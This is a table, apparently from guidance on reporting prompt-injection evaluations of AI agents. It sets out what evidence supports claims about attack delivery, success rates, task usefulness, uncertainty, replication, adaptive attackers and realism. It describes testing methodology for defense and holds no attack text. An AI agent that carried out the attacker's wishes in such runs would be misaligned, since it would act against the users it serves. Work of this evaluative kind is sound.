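| Delivery | The text that the model received in each run, and the reason for every missing instruction | These attacks reached the agent. | The grader judged them correctly. |
| Scoring | A written definition of a successful attack, results without the planted text, and records that two people have read, including recorded failures | The agent did what the attacker wanted in this many runs. | Other scenarios would give a similar rate. |
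| Usefulness | The share of user tasks completed, with and without attacks | The agent resists these attacks while doing its job. | The tasks resemble users' real work. |
| Uncertainty | Counts as well as percentages, an interval, and the number of distinct attacks | The rate for scenarios written in the same way is probably within this range. | The range covers other kinds of attack. |
| Second team | Both teams' results for each scenario | The result does not depend on one team's software. | The shared scenarios and definition of success are sound. |
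| Adapted attacks | What the attackers knew, what they practised on, and how much time and how many attempts they had | Attackers with these resources succeeded this often. | Attackers with more resources would do no better. |
| Realism | A sample of the mail and requests that a deployed agent handles | The scenarios resemble this agent's work in these respects. | The rate applies to other companies, or to future attacks. |
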